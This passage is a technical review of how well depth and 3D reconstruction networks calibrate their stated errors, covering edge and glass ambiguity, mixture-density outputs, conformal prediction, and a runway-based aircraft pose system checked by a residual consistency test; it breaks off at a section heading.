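Actual errors were 2.4 times as large as stated in the median setting, and 2.8 times as large for the five models trained against ground truth (the first five in the table). All 1,224 failed bins from those five models were overconfident. If errors are exponentially distributed and 2.4 times as large as stated, a sphere meant to contain 90% of true points will contain about 62%. The median coverage in the audit was 57%.

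The audit counted size errors for MASt3R but removed them for DUSt3R, so MASt3R had a harder test. Its 29% therefore does not mean that its confidence is less useful than DUSt3R's.

### Worst where confidence is highest

The ratio of actual to stated error rose with confidence for every model except StreamVGGT when measured against its teacher. For MASt3R's most confident pixels, a stated error of 1 cm corresponded to an actual error of about 15 cm. Raising the confidence threshold still removes more bad points than good ones, but it keeps the points whose errors are most understated.

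Deng and colleagues describe this trend with an exponent b. When the stated error rises tenfold, the actual error rises by a factor of 10^b, so b should be 1 for the two to rise in proportion. The median b was 0.65 over all settings and 0.30 for MASt3R. With b = 0.30, a pixel whose stated error is ten times smaller than another's has an actual error only half as large. Software that weights pixels by 1/σ², with σ proportional to α/C, would give it 100 times the other's weight, although the actual errors justify only four times.

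The constant multiplier in MP-SfM cannot correct this, and neither can those tested on KITTI. Pataki and colleagues found a similar problem in Metric3D-v2, which estimates depth from one image. They rescaled its uncertainties, which helped overall but not for the most confident 10% of pixels, so they set a minimum σ of 2 cm.

### Would more training help?

A network might be overconfident only because its confidence output needed more training. To test this, Deng and colleagues kept the rest of DUSt3R fixed and trained a new confidence output on two of the datasets that Wang and colleagues had used. The new output became calibrated on the training frames but was still overconfident on frames outside the training set.

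They then resumed training the released DUSt3R on CO3Dv2, a collection of videos of single objects that was also part of its original training data. The error ratio fell from 2.79 to 1.10 after about 300 updates and stayed between 0.91 and 1.12 over ten more passes through the data. Training therefore reaches the optimum of the loss quickly and would stay there in a longer run. The optimum does not carry over to images outside the training set.

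The experiment also suggests that training the model for a few hundred updates on labelled images from the place where it will be used could fix the problem. Deng and colleagues did not test this on a kind of scene that was new to DUSt3R.

Faulty ground truth is not the main cause of the overconfidence either. DUSt3R was just as overconfident on computer-generated scenes, where the true positions are known exactly. Even under generous assumptions, measurement noise could explain at most 12.7% of the failing bins.

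Other methods of estimating uncertainty had different faults. Marigold, which can generate several depth maps for one image, was overconfident when the audit used the spread of ten maps as the uncertainty. Its 90% intervals contained only 17% to 41% of true values. UniDepth v2, which predicts its own error directly, was underconfident, and its predicted errors were 3 to 34 times too large. In *Trust It or Not*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added an output to MASt3R that gives a probability distribution for each point. This lowered AUSE, which measures only ranking, by 41% on one indoor dataset.

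### A repair with two constants

Because the ratio changes with confidence, Deng and colleagues replace α/C with a power law:

corrected error = k × α / C^b

The constant k sets the overall size of the stated error, and b sets how it changes with confidence. As long as b is positive, higher confidence still means a smaller stated error, so the ranking stays the same. With each model's median constants, the correction multiplies DUSt3R's stated error by 1.4 at C = 2 and by 2.3 at C = 20, and MASt3R's by 3.1 and 12.9.

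They fitted k and b on half of each dataset's scenes and tested them on the other half. In the test, the median setting was off by a factor of 1.11, and coverage at a nominal 90% was 90.5%. A single multiplier per dataset did almost as well on average, with a factor of 1.14, but it overstated errors at low confidence and understated them at high confidence.

This repair requires ground truth from each dataset. For a new dataset, Deng and colleagues used the median constants from the other twelve. The median setting was then off by a factor of 1.35, and 74% of settings improved. The table shows the typical factor by which each model's stated errors were off.

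| Model | Uncorrected | Constants from other datasets | Constants from a few scenes of the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUSt3R | 1.78 | 1.42 | 1.12 |
| MonST3R | 2.54 | 1.24 | 1.14 |
| MASt3R | 5.65 | 2.22 | 1.18 |
| CUT3R | 3.39 | 1.74 | 1.13 |
| St4RTrack | 3.00 | 1.58 | 1.06 |
| StreamVGGT, against its teacher | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| VGGT | 1.90 | 1.52 | 1.12 |

It is therefore worth measuring a few scenes at the site where a system will work, above all for MASt3R. Even then, the repair works for the dataset as a whole but not for single scenes. In the median setting, the dataset's overall coverage was almost exactly the intended 90%, but only a third of the held-out scenes had coverage between 85% and 95%.

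The same confidence score corresponds to larger errors in some scenes than in others. When Deng and colleagues gave each scene its own multiplier, calculated from that scene's ground truth, 87% of scenes came within five points of the target. A robot entering a new building has no ground truth, so it can't calculate this multiplier. Deng and colleagues also tried four published methods that give more weight to calibration images similar to the new one, measuring similarity by how many pixels fall in each confidence bin. None of the methods increased the share of scenes near the target.

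### A guarantee on average

Conformal prediction turns an uncertainty score into intervals with guaranteed coverage, but the guarantee applies on average over a dataset, not to each scene. The method requires calibration examples with ground truth, but the score does not have to match the size of the actual errors. *Repairing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry* (2026) applies conformal prediction to the disagreement between several versions of a depth network.

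Suppose an engineer picks one random pixel from each of nine rooms and divides its actual error by its stated error. The results are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.3, 2.8 and 3.6. For 90% coverage, the engineer uses the largest, 3.6, as the multiplier. If the stated error at a pixel in a tenth room is 5 cm, the interval extends 18 cm on either side of the estimate.

The guarantee holds because, if the tenth room comes from the same mix of rooms as the first nine, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the ten places when the ratios are ranked from smallest to largest. It exceeds 3.6 only if it is the largest of the ten, which has a probability of one in ten. In general, with m calibration examples, the multiplier for 90% coverage is the ratio in position 0.9 × (m + 1), rounded up. With fewer than nine examples, that position does not exist, so the interval has to be infinite.

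The 90% is an average over all the rooms the engineer might have drawn, both for calibration and for the test. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this marginal coverage. Suppose half the rooms are offices, where the ratio of actual to stated error is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half are glass-walled lobbies, where it is spread evenly between 0 and 3. With many calibration examples, the multiplier settles at 2.4. It then covers every pixel in the offices and 80% of those in the lobbies, which averages to 90%, but a robot that works only in lobbies gets 80% coverage.

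An engineer who knows which rooms are lobbies can solve the problem by calibrating them separately, with a multiplier of 2.7 for lobbies and 0.9 for offices. Deng and colleagues had no such groups to use because they could not establish whether any visible property of a scene predicts its error level. A better formula cannot guarantee coverage for every possible scene either. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) presents a theorem that intervals with guaranteed coverage for each individual input, without assumptions about the data, have infinite average length. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) likewise concludes that such coverage requires useless prediction sets.

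A weaker guarantee for whole images is possible. In *View-Structured Conformal Prediction for 3D Gaussian Splatting*, Chu, Pan and Shi (2026) predicted intervals for colours instead of depths, using software that draws a scene from new viewpoints. When they calibrated on pixels pooled from many views, the intervals contained 89.9% of the true colours overall, but they covered at least 90% of the pixels in only 61.4% of views.

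They then treated each view as one example. For every calibration view, they found the multiplier needed to cover 90% of its pixels, then applied the conformal rule to those multipliers. About 92% of new views then reached the 90% target. The same calculation would work for depth, given enough calibration views with ground truth. One view in ten could still miss the target, and those views could all come from the lobbies.

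## Pixels at object edges and on glass

The intervals in the previous section all extend from one estimated depth. They describe a pixel poorly when its plausible depths are far apart and no depth in between is plausible, as at the edges of objects and on glass. At an edge, the correct depth is either the object's or the background's, and it may be unclear from the image which. On glass, such as the shop window described earlier, a pixel has two correct depths.

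### A calibrated distribution around empty space

Suppose a pixel lies on the edge of a chair 2 m away, in front of a wall 10 m away. Among training pixels that look the same, 60% have the chair's depth and 40% have the wall's. The best single depth estimate then depends on how training penalises errors.

| Training loss | Best output for this pixel |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 5.2 m |
| Gaussian loss | 5.2 m, with σ = 3.9 m |
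| Absolute error | 2 m |
| Laplace loss | 2 m, with a spread of 3.2 m |

Suppose a pixel has a 60% chance of showing a chair 2 m away and a 40% chance of showing a wall 10 m away. A network trained with squared error learns to predict the mean, 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 m, where there is no surface. Training with a Gaussian loss adds an error bar but keeps the same centre, so the bell curve is highest in empty space. It gives a probability of about 10% to the metre around 5.2 m, 7% to the metre around the chair and 5% to the metre around the wall, while the true probabilities are 0%, 60% and 40%.

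The usual calibration checks would not catch this. The root-mean-square error is 3.9 m, the same as σ, so the error ratio is exactly 1. The ±2σ interval runs from −2.6 m to 13.0 m and contains both surfaces.

With absolute error, the best output is instead the median, which is the chair's depth. Between the two surfaces, moving the estimate 1 m towards the wall adds 1 m of error in 60% of cases and removes 1 m in the other 40%, so the average error rises by 0.2 m. The Laplace loss gives the same centre and a spread equal to the average absolute error, 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 m.

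### How points end up between surfaces

Depth maps often contain flying points, which are 3D points in the empty space between an object and its background. They can make a robot's map show an obstacle where there is only air. In *Modeling Depth Ambiguity*, Bian, Xu and Gao (2026) attribute them to predicting only one depth per pixel. They argue that when a network cannot determine which of two surfaces a pixel belongs to, training pulls its estimate to a depth between them.

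The arithmetic above explains the flying points for networks trained with squared error. But VGGT and Depth Anything 3, the networks the paper sets out to fix, use the confidence-weighted loss from the previous section, which amounts to a Laplace loss. In the example, this loss is lowest when the predicted depth is on the chair. Depths between the two surfaces do as well as the surfaces only when each surface has a probability of exactly 50%, so the loss alone does not explain the flying points in these networks.

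An appendix to the paper gives a better reason. To switch a pixel from the wall to the chair, a network with one output has to move that output through the gap. Bian and colleagues argue that this correction is slow and often incomplete for ambiguous pixels. The example supports their argument, because the net pull towards the chair comes from the difference between 60% and 40% and shrinks as the odds approach even. The loss also divides the pull by the spread, so the pull is 32 times weaker with a spread of 3.2 m than with one of 0.1 m.

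The same problem can arise after training. Across the edge of the chair, the probability that a pixel shows the wall rises from near 0% to near 100%, and the ideal output jumps from 2 m to 10 m where that probability passes 50%. A network whose output changes smoothly will produce a steep ramp instead of a jump, and the pixels on the ramp become flying points.

Bian and colleagues trained a version of Depth Anything 3 that gives several candidate depths with probabilities, and used the average of the candidates as its output. On a set of indoor scenes called NRGBD, its points at object edges were on average 114 mm from the nearest true surface, compared with 54 mm for an ordinary Depth Anything 3 with the same additional training. If the ordinary network had averaged the foreground and background depths at every uncertain pixel, its error should have been closer to 114 mm. The comparison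 is rough because the two networks differ, but it suggests that a single-depth network trained on absolute error usually outputs a depth near one of the two surfaces and only sometimes a depth between them.

### Several candidates for each pixel

The remedy of Bian and colleagues is a mixture density, a probability distribution built from several simpler ones. For each pixel, the network outputs K candidate depths D_k. Each has a spread b_k and a weight π_k, and the weights add up to 1. In the Laplace version, the probability density at depth D is

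p(D) = Σ π_k × exp(−|D − D_k| / b_k) / (2b_k)

and the training loss is −log p(D), evaluated at the true depth. With K = 1, this is the ordinary Laplace loss. The default version uses four Gaussians on the logarithm of depth.

For the chair pixel, the network can put one candidate at 2 m with a weight of 0.6 and another at 10 m with a weight of 0.4. If both have a spread of 0.1 m, the average loss is −0.94, compared with 2.86 for the best single Laplace distribution.

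Training needs only one true depth per pixel, because pixels that look alike have the chair's depth in some training images and the wall's depth in others, and each candidate can account for one group. The candidates stay separate because the loss moves each one in proportion to its responsibility, which is the share of p(D) that it contributes at the true depth (see the appendix). When the true depth is the chair's 2 m, the candidate at the wall's 10 m contributes a share of about e^−80, so it barely moves. Under a single-depth loss, the same label would move an estimate at 10 m away from the wall's depth.

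Each label with a true depth of 2 m raises the chair's weight, and each label of 10 m lowers it. These effects balance at weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so the weights should match how often each surface was the correct one in training.

This argument applies once the candidates have separated. Every candidate starts as a copy of the original network's output, and Bian and colleagues add random noise to the copies so that they can separate. Their images of the individual candidates show that this works, since at edges some candidates follow the object and others follow the background.

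### Choosing one surface

Most software takes a single depth map as input, so the system still outputs one depth per pixel. It calculates p(D) at each of the network's candidate depths and selects the one where p(D) is highest. The output therefore lies on a real surface if the candidates do.

Because the rule uses p(D) instead of the weights alone, candidates at similar depths add to each other's density. Suppose two candidates at 2 m have weights of 0.3 each and one at 10 m has a weight of 0.4, all with spreads of 0.1 m. The density is 3 at the chair and 2 at the wall, so the rule selects the chair, although the candidate at 10 m has the largest weight.

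The rule also favours precise candidates over probable ones. If the two candidates at 2 m had a spread of 0.5 m, the density there would fall to 0.6, and the system would report the wall despite a 60% probability that the pixel shows the chair. For a vehicle or robot, mistaking the chair for the wall would be more dangerous than the reverse. Software with access to all the candidates could instead brake for the nearest one with a significant weight. Its designers would need to know whether candidates with a weight of 5% are correct 5% of the time, but Bian and colleagues test only the selected depths, not the calibration of the weights.

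### What happened at the edges

The table gives the average distance from predicted edge points to the nearest true surface point, for five versions of Depth Anything 3. Bian and colleagues trained all but the released version on the same data.

| Version | NRGBD | HiRoom |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 57 mm | 42 mm |
| One depth, further training | 54 mm | 38 mm |
| Several depths, trained with absolute error | 50 mm | 39 mm |
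| Several depths, trained with squared error | 56 mm | 46.5 mm |
| Several depths, trained with the mixture loss | 25 mm | 31 mm |

Extra outputs helped little without the mixture loss. The change adds little computation, as the default version ran at 33.3 frames per second, against 36.8 for the released network. VGGT improved by a similar amount, from 60 to 28 mm on NRGBD and from 58 to 45 mm on HiRoom. On a third indoor dataset, 7Scenes, both networks improved less, from 41 to 35 mm.

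This score is good at detecting flying points but poor at detecting when the system chooses the wrong surface. If a pixel shows the wall just beside the chair and the system gives it the chair's depth, the resulting point is next to the chair and has a tiny error under this score, even though the pixel's true depth is 8 m greater.

A second published score, the Chamfer distance, also includes the distance from each true point to the nearest predicted one. The figures are consistent with a plain average of the two directions. If Bian and colleagues calculated it that way, the distance from true points to predicted ones rose slightly with the mixture loss, from 44 to 46 mm on NRGBD and from 34 to 38 mm on HiRoom. Pixels assigned to the wrong surface could cause this by leaving small gaps in the correct surface.

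Choosing a surface also makes the largest errors larger. In the chair example, an output of 2 m is exactly right 60% of the time and 8 m off otherwise, so its root-mean-square error is 5.1 m. The useless answer of 5.2 m has a lower error, 3.9 m. A developer who compared the two outputs by this measure would pick the one that creates flying points.

Edges cover few pixels, so they have little effect on overall accuracy. With the mixture, the average relative error of Depth Anything 3 fell from 6.1% to 4.4% on KITTI but rose from 4.9% to 5.3% on Bonn, an indoor video dataset. VGGT's error on Bonn rose more, from 5.5% to 7.6%. Using more candidates can also increase error. On HiRoom, four candidates gave a Chamfer distance of 34 mm, compared with 40 mm for the released network, but eight gave 44.5 mm.

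The sky has no finite depth, so Bian and colleagues added a candidate with a fixed, very large depth and labeled a pixel as sky when this candidate had the largest weight. Their sky regions overlapped the true ones by 95% and 83% on two animated film sequences, but by almost nothing on a third, where the sky filled most of the picture. Their training images included no such scenes.

### When both depths are correct

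A mixture whose weights add up to 1 suits a pixel at the edge of a chair in front of a wall, because only one of the two depths can be right. If a glass door replaces the chair, both depths are right, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would wrongly imply that either the door or the wall is missing.

Leistner, Mackowiak and colleagues (2022) treated pixels at edges and on glass alike in *Towards Multimodal Depth Estimation from Light Fields*. They worked with light fields, which are pictures of one scene from a grid of cameras, and generated 110 artificial scenes, recording every surface visible at each pixel and its share of the pixel's colour. They used that share as a probability. This makes sense at an edge, because if a chair covers 60% of a pixel's area, a random point in the pixel has a 60% chance of falling on the chair. They call it a simplifying assumption for tinted or printed glass, where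 a faint pane that supplies 5% of the colour is still certain to be there.

Leistner and colleagues also compared a network that predicts a single Laplace peak with one that divides the range of disparities into 108 bins and gives each a probability. The binned network came closer to the true distribution at pixels with two surfaces, but its uncertainty estimates ranked errors much less accurately, with an AUSE of 0.272 against 0.071 (lower is better). They recommend the single peak when an application needs one value and a measure of trust in it.

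For many tasks involving glass, one depth value per pixel is not enough. A robot taking an item out of a clear plastic box has to avoid the box and reach the item. Measuring how well software handles this is difficult because laser light passes through glass, so a scanner may record only what is behind it. In *Seeing and Seeing Through the Glass*, Wen, Zuo and colleagues (2025) therefore labelled 1,500 photographs by hand, marking which points are nearer instead of how far away they are. They numbered the surfaces along each line of sight, so the outside of a glass lid is layer 1, its underside is layer 2 and the food in the pot is layer 3.

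Ten existing models had difficulty even with the front layer alone. Depth Pro was the best at comparing two points, with 87.4% of pairs right. Depth Anything V2 was the best on groups of four points, with the whole order right in 70.4% of them.

### Which surface a model reports

Some of those failures may come from models that measured the background correctly. *One Scene, Two Depths* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces MD-3k, a test of whether a model estimates depth to the glass or to the background behind it. The test has 3,161 photographs of scenes with glass, each with one pair of points. The labels show which point is nearer on the glass and, separately, which is nearer on the background.

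On a glass wall that runs away from the camera at an angle, the left of two points might be 2 m away and the right 3 m. Behind the glass, a corner might be 10 m away at the left point and a cabinet 5 m away at the right. A model that reports the glass places the left point nearer, and a model that reports the background places the right point nearer. The order reverses between the glass and the background in 1,378 of the pairs of points and stays the same in the other 1,783. The table shows what several models reported for the reversing pairs.

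| Model | Order matches the glass | Order matches the background |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V1 | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| DPT | 10.2% | 89.8% |
| Depth Anything V2, outdoor version | 36.2% | 63.8% |
| Depth Anything V2 | 65.3% | 34.7% |
| Depth Pro | 67.6% | 32.4% |
| Depth Anything V2, indoor version | 69.6% | 30.4% |

The rows for Depth Anything refer to its largest size. A developer who replaced V1 with V2 would usually get the depth of the glass where V1 gave the depth of the background, and the output would not flag the change. Xu and colleagues link a model's tendency to give one surface or the other to its training data. An ultrasonic sensor detects the near surface of a window, while a laser may measure the room beyond it, and makers of synthetic images have to decide which surface to record. The indoor and outdoor versions of Depth Anything V2 support the link to training data, since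 they tend to give the depth of opposite surfaces.

No single depth map can match both layers when a pair's depth order reverses between them, so even a perfect map could match both in only 1,783 of the 3,161 photographs (56.4%).

Xu and colleagues worked around this limit without retraining by running the same model twice. For the second run, they filtered the photograph, replacing each pixel with the difference between it and its four neighbours to emphasise fine detail. With this input, Depth Anything V2 usually estimated the depth of the background instead, and its depth order matched the glass in only 15.9% of reversing pairs. Together, the two depth maps were correct for both layers in 75.5% of all photographs and 52.2% of those with reversing pairs. Random guesses would be correct for both layers in 25% of reversing pairs.

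To calculate these scores, Xu and colleagues used the benchmark's labels to choose which map represents the glass, making one choice per model and applying it to every photograph. The choice differs between models, because DPT's depth estimates match the background in the ordinary picture and lean slightly towards the glass in the filtered one. Without labels, a robot could not tell which map represents the glass. It could not simply take the smaller depth at each pixel, because Depth Anything V2 gives relative depth, and the two maps may have different scales. Xu and colleagues note that practical use would need labelled examples or another program to make the choice.

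The filter also does not work with every model. UniDepth V2 gave the background's depth about 73% of the time with either picture, and its two maps got both layers right for only 13.6% of reversing pairs. The method can also fail on textured glass. A more conventional approach did about as well overall. It detects the glass region, takes the background from Depth Anything V1 and fills in the glass as a flat surface from the depths around it. This scored 75.8%, or 82.5% when Xu and colleagues supplied the true outline of the glass.

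### Repeated samples

Without a filter, diffusion models can give different depth maps for the same picture. They produce a map by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, so different starting noise can lead to a different map. *Monocular Depth Estimation using Diffusion Models* (Saxena, Kar and colleagues, 2023) shows examples with glass doors and windows in which some maps give the depth of the glass and others the depth of the surface behind it.

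The examples do not establish how often each surface appears. Saxena and colleagues attribute the variety in the samples to the sensor data. If so, a 60% share of samples at the glass would reflect how often depth sensors detected glass in training, not the probability that glass is present. Samples can also vary too little to cover the true depth, as they did for Marigold, another diffusion model, in the audit of reconstruction models.

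Saxena and colleagues average up to eight samples for their benchmark scores, which reduced the root-mean-square error on NYUv2 from 0.324 m to 0.314 m. But if five samples place a pixel on a glass door at 2 m and three place it on the wall behind at 10 m, the average is 5 m, in the empty space between them. Saxena and colleagues also enlarge each depth map by interpolating between neighbouring pixels, which can create flying points at edges even when only one sample is used.

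*SCADE* (Uy, Martin-Brualla and colleagues, 2023) builds a 3D model of a room from a small number of photographs. It generates many depth maps for each photograph and keeps them separate, and its training loss favours depths that are consistent across all the photographs. If one photograph is consistent with a panel at 2 m or 4 m and another with a panel at 3 m or 4 m, measured along the same line of sight, only 4 m fits both. Summarising the first photograph's estimates as 3 m with σ = 1 m would have pulled the model towards the wrong depth.

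More views can show which surface a pixel at an object's edge belongs to, but a pixel on a glass wall should keep two depths even with more views, one for the glass and one for the surface behind it. SCADE can represent both because its 3D model can still have several peaks along one line of sight after training.

### Outputs with room for two surfaces

Networks can also learn to output the depths of both surfaces directly. For glass, Bian and colleagues changed their mixture so that each of the two candidate depths has its own weight between 0 and 1, and the weights no longer have to add up to 1. Training pushes both weights towards 1 on glass and their sum towards 1 everywhere else. When the sum exceeds 1.5, the system outputs both depths. Otherwise, it selects one as before. For example, weights of 0.95 and 0.9 indicate two surfaces, while 0.6 and 0.4 indicate one surface of uncertain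 depth.

The threshold brings back some of the original problem. With weights of 0.9 and 0.5, which sum to 1.4, the system drops one surface and gives no sign that it nearly included it. This version also needs training images with the depths of both surfaces, which in practice means synthetic images.

Wen and Deng (2026), in *SeeGroup*, replace probability with intensity, the expected number of surfaces per metre along the line of sight. A probability density has a total area of 1. An intensity has an area equal to the expected number of surfaces, so a glass door in front of a wall should have an area of 2. The main part of the training loss is

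L = −Σ log Λ(d_i)

where Λ is the intensity and the d_i are the true depths at the pixel. Since the order of a sum does not matter, the network does not have to put the nearest surface in the first depth map. That rule causes trouble where two panes overlap. The first map would show the front pane and then jump to the rear one where the front pane ends. SeeGroup can keep each pane in its own map. A second term in the loss discourages extra surfaces by penalising any predicted depth that is far from every true one.

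SeeGroup builds Λ from four Laplace curves, each with an area of 1, by taking the highest curve at each depth. Curves that coincide count once, so four curves on the same wall still represent one surface. But the curves have no weights, and two well-separated peaks always represent two surfaces. SeeGroup therefore cannot represent a 60% chance of a chair and a 40% chance of a wall, and at an ambiguous edge it may report both.

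On the hand-labelled photographs, SeeGroup was 70.1% accurate for groups of four points, compared with 61.3% for a version of Depth Anything V2 adapted to output several layers. Both were 82.6% accurate for pairs. Bian and colleagues compared SeeGroup with their own mixture model, and which did better depended on the images. On synthetic scenes, the relative error for the rearmost surface was 18.2% for their model and 28.2% for SeeGroup. Of the real photographs, they kept only those in which two people agreed that the depth order was visible.

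| Model | Pairs in the right order | Groups of four in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything 3, one depth per pixel | 78.9% | 31.4% |
| Mixture with independent weights | 80.6% | 26.8% |
| SeeGroup | 81.6% | 32.0% |

The mixture's advantage on synthetic glass did not carry over, and it did worse than the unmodified network for groups of four. SeeGroup beat the unmodified network by less than one percentage point.

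Stereo cameras have the same difficulty, because a matching program can match either a faint reflection on the glass or the scene behind it. *Multi-Label Stereo Matching for Transparent Scene Depth Estimation* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes software that outputs two disparities per pixel, each with its own Gaussian distribution, and a correlation between them. The software treats a correlation below 0.5 as a sign of two surfaces, and above that it merges the disparities into one. In training, the target for the correlation is 0 on glass and 0.95 elsewhere, so it serves as a glass detector and does not measure how the errors in the two disparities are related.

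On synthetic rooms, the basic network located the front surface about as well as RAFT-Stereo, the single-depth network it extends. Its average disparity error was 0.96 pixels, and RAFT-Stereo's was 0.94. It also located the background behind the glass, with an error of 1.39 pixels. Across both surfaces, its average depth error was 1.4 cm, compared with 18.8 cm for RAFT-Stereo, which can estimate the depth of only one surface.

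The two-surface network did less well on real glass. The Booster dataset consists mainly of objects on tables, and its benchmark evaluates one depth per pixel. On transparent surfaces, the network had an average error of 5.33 pixels, compared with 5.10 for RAFT-Stereo and 3.87 for the best single-depth network. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Booster's many small glass objects, since they designed their method for larger transparent surfaces such as doors and windows.

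## An aircraft measuring its position from the runway

Aeronautical databases give the coordinates of a runway's four corners, so software that finds those corners in an image from an approaching aircraft's camera can calculate where the aircraft is. A car's software has no such record of the height of the pedestrian ahead. Researchers at Stanford University and Airbus are developing a runway-based system to complement satellite navigation, which jamming can disrupt.

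In the group's system, a neural network locates the runway corners and estimates the uncertainty, σ, of each location. A solver then finds the aircraft position that best fits the corners, and a consistency test accepts or rejects the result. In August 2026 the group added a calculation of how large an error the test could miss.

### Finding the corners

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 224-by-224-pixel crops that contain the whole runway. For each runway corner, the network produces a coarse grid of scores. The software converts these scores into probabilities, then averages the positions of the grid cells, weighted by their probabilities. The average can fall between cells, so it can be more precise than the grid.

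Averaging can also give a wrong estimate, as it did at the edge of a chair. If the scores had one peak at the true corner and another at the corner of a taxiway, the average would lie between them.

The network also outputs a horizontal and a vertical σ for each corner, which it learns with the Gaussian loss. The table compares the mean error of three standard networks on 1,261 validation images when they use the weighted average and when they use an ordinary output layer that calculates the coordinates directly.

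| Network | Ordinary output layer | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.46 pixels | 0.80 pixels |
| ResNet50 | 2.50 pixels | 0.65 pixels |
| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 pixels | 0.50 pixels |

These are crop pixels. When a runway was too large to fit in the crop, the software shrank the image before cropping it, so one crop pixel could cover several pixels of the original photograph.

Valentin and colleagues found that ResNet18 with the weighted average typically gave a σ of about 1 pixel, which was slightly too small. Raising every σ by about 20% (an error ratio of about 1.2) would have calibrated it fully on the validation images. The training and validation images came from a random split of one collection, so pictures of the same runway could be in both sets. A 20% increase may therefore not be enough at an unfamiliar airport.

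### From pixels to metres

The solver estimates the aircraft's pose, which consists of three position coordinates and three attitude angles (pitch, roll and heading). Four corners supply eight measurements, one horizontal and one vertical for each corner. The solver tries a pose, calculates where the corners would appear from there, and adjusts the pose to minimise the sum of (gap / σ)² over the eight measurements, where the gap is the difference between the calculated and measured values. A corner with a large σ therefore has less influence.

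The width of the runway's near end shows how pixel errors turn into metres. If the runway is W metres wide and its near end is w pixels wide in the image, then

Z = f × W / w

This is the stereo formula with the runway's width in place of the baseline, so the uncertainty again grows with the square of distance. The table assumes a 50 m runway, a focal length of 7,350 pixels and σ = 1 pixel for each corner's horizontal position.

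| Distance to the runway | Width of the near end in the image | σ of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 368 pixels | 4 m |
| 2 km | 184 pixels | 15 m |
| 6 km | 61 pixels | 140 m |

The solver's own uncertainty is different because it uses all four corners and may also have to work out the attitude. In an earlier paper, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features*, compared ways to calculate it. One method adds simulated noise to the corners, solves for the pose again and repeats this hundreds of times. The spread of the answers is the uncertainty. A much faster method uses the approximation

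Σ_pose = (Jᵀ Σ_pixels⁻¹ J)⁻¹

where Σ_pixels contains the variances of the corner measurements and J records how far each corner moves in the image when the pose changes slightly. The result, Σ_pose, contains the variance of each part of the pose and the correlations between them.

The approximation took 0.4 milliseconds, compared with 54 milliseconds for 100 repeated solutions and 311 milliseconds for 500. In simulations with Gaussian noise, both methods were calibrated. The researchers then drew a quarter of the errors from a bell curve three times as wide as the one used for the rest, to imitate occasional large mistakes. Only the repeated solutions remained calibrated.

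### Checking the corners against each other

If the network detects some other feature as the end of the runway, it may give the wrong corners a small σ, because it learned σ from its errors in training. Valentin and colleagues therefore adapted a test from satellite navigation, receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A satellite receiver has to solve for four unknowns, its three position coordinates and the error of its clock. With signals from more than four satellites, it can check whether they are all consistent with one position.

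The runway version works in the same way. After solving for the pose, the software calculates where the corners should appear from that pose and compares them with where the network marked them. The remaining gaps are the residuals. Large residuals mean that no pose fits all four corners. The test statistic is

T = Σ (residual / σ)²

summed over the eight measurements. If every residual is half its σ, T is 8 × 0.25 = 2. If every residual is twice its σ, T is 32.

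If the errors are Gaussian and σ is the right size, T follows a chi-squared distribution. This is the distribution of a sum of squared Gaussian errors, each divided by its standard deviation. It has a number of degrees of freedom, here 8 − 6 = 2, because the solver can use its six unknowns to remove six of the eight possible disagreements. With two degrees of freedom, the probability that T exceeds a value t by chance is

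P(T > t) = e^(−t/2)

A T of 2 or more would occur in 37% of good images, so it is no cause for concern. A T of 32 would occur in about one in ten million. Engineers choose the threshold from the false alarms they can accept. Rejecting images with T above 9.2 discards 1% of good ones, and a threshold of 23 discards one in 100,000. (The algorithm printed in the 2025 paper has the inequality the other way round, but the paper's text and results make clear that the test rejects large residuals.)

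In one of the paper's examples, the network placed the far end of a runway 184 m too near. No viewpoint makes a 3,000 m runway look exactly like one of 2,816 m, so such an error leaves large residuals. Valentin and colleagues simulated the same mistake for all their validation images by shifting the reference positions of the far corners by 184 m. The resulting values of T were clearly separate from those calculated without the shift, which closely followed the chi-squared distribution. The experiment covers one kind of mistake at one size, and a smaller shift would be harder to detect.

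The test depends on an accurate σ. If the true σ is 20% larger than the one used, T comes out 1.44 times too large, and a threshold meant to reject one good image in 100,000 rejects about one in 3,000. If the σ used is twice the true value, T is a quarter of what it should be, and a fault has to be twice as large to produce the same T.

Valentin and colleagues prefer slight underconfidence because, they argue, it keeps the test sensitive, though with more false alarms. The formula implies the opposite, that a larger σ leads to fewer alarms and more missed faults. A better argument for underconfidence is that a larger σ widens the error bar on the position.

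### Errors that all the corners share

The test can detect only inconsistency between the corners. Suppose the network marks all four 10 pixels too far to the left. With the camera in the table above, turning the aircraft by 0.08° would shift the whole runway in the image by almost the same amount. The solver's estimate therefore includes that turn, and T stays small.

A uniform shift like this mainly affects the heading, but other shared errors affect the position. If the network marks every corner where it would appear from 50 m closer, the solver places the aircraft 50 m too close and the fit is perfect. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test weakens as the corners' errors become more correlated and cannot detect a fault when they are perfectly correlated.

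The 2024 paper reports such correlations in real sensor measurements. In its simulations, position estimates remained calibrated when the solver was given the correlations between errors. Treating the errors as independent made the estimates appear more precise but left them overconfident. The 2025 network outputs a σ for each coordinate but no correlations, so the solver cannot get them from it. A depth map with a separate σ for each pixel likewise doesn't show whether the pixels share a scale error.

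Errors can also persist from one image to the next, but the usual Kalman filter assumes that each new position estimate has independent errors. To reduce the correlation in a test on one real approach, Valentin and colleagues used images at least a second apart. The filter halved the stated uncertainty along each of the three axes. This uncertainty remained approximately calibrated for each axis separately but not for all three together, which means the filter incorrectly estimated how their errors were related.

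### A bound that allows for a missed fault

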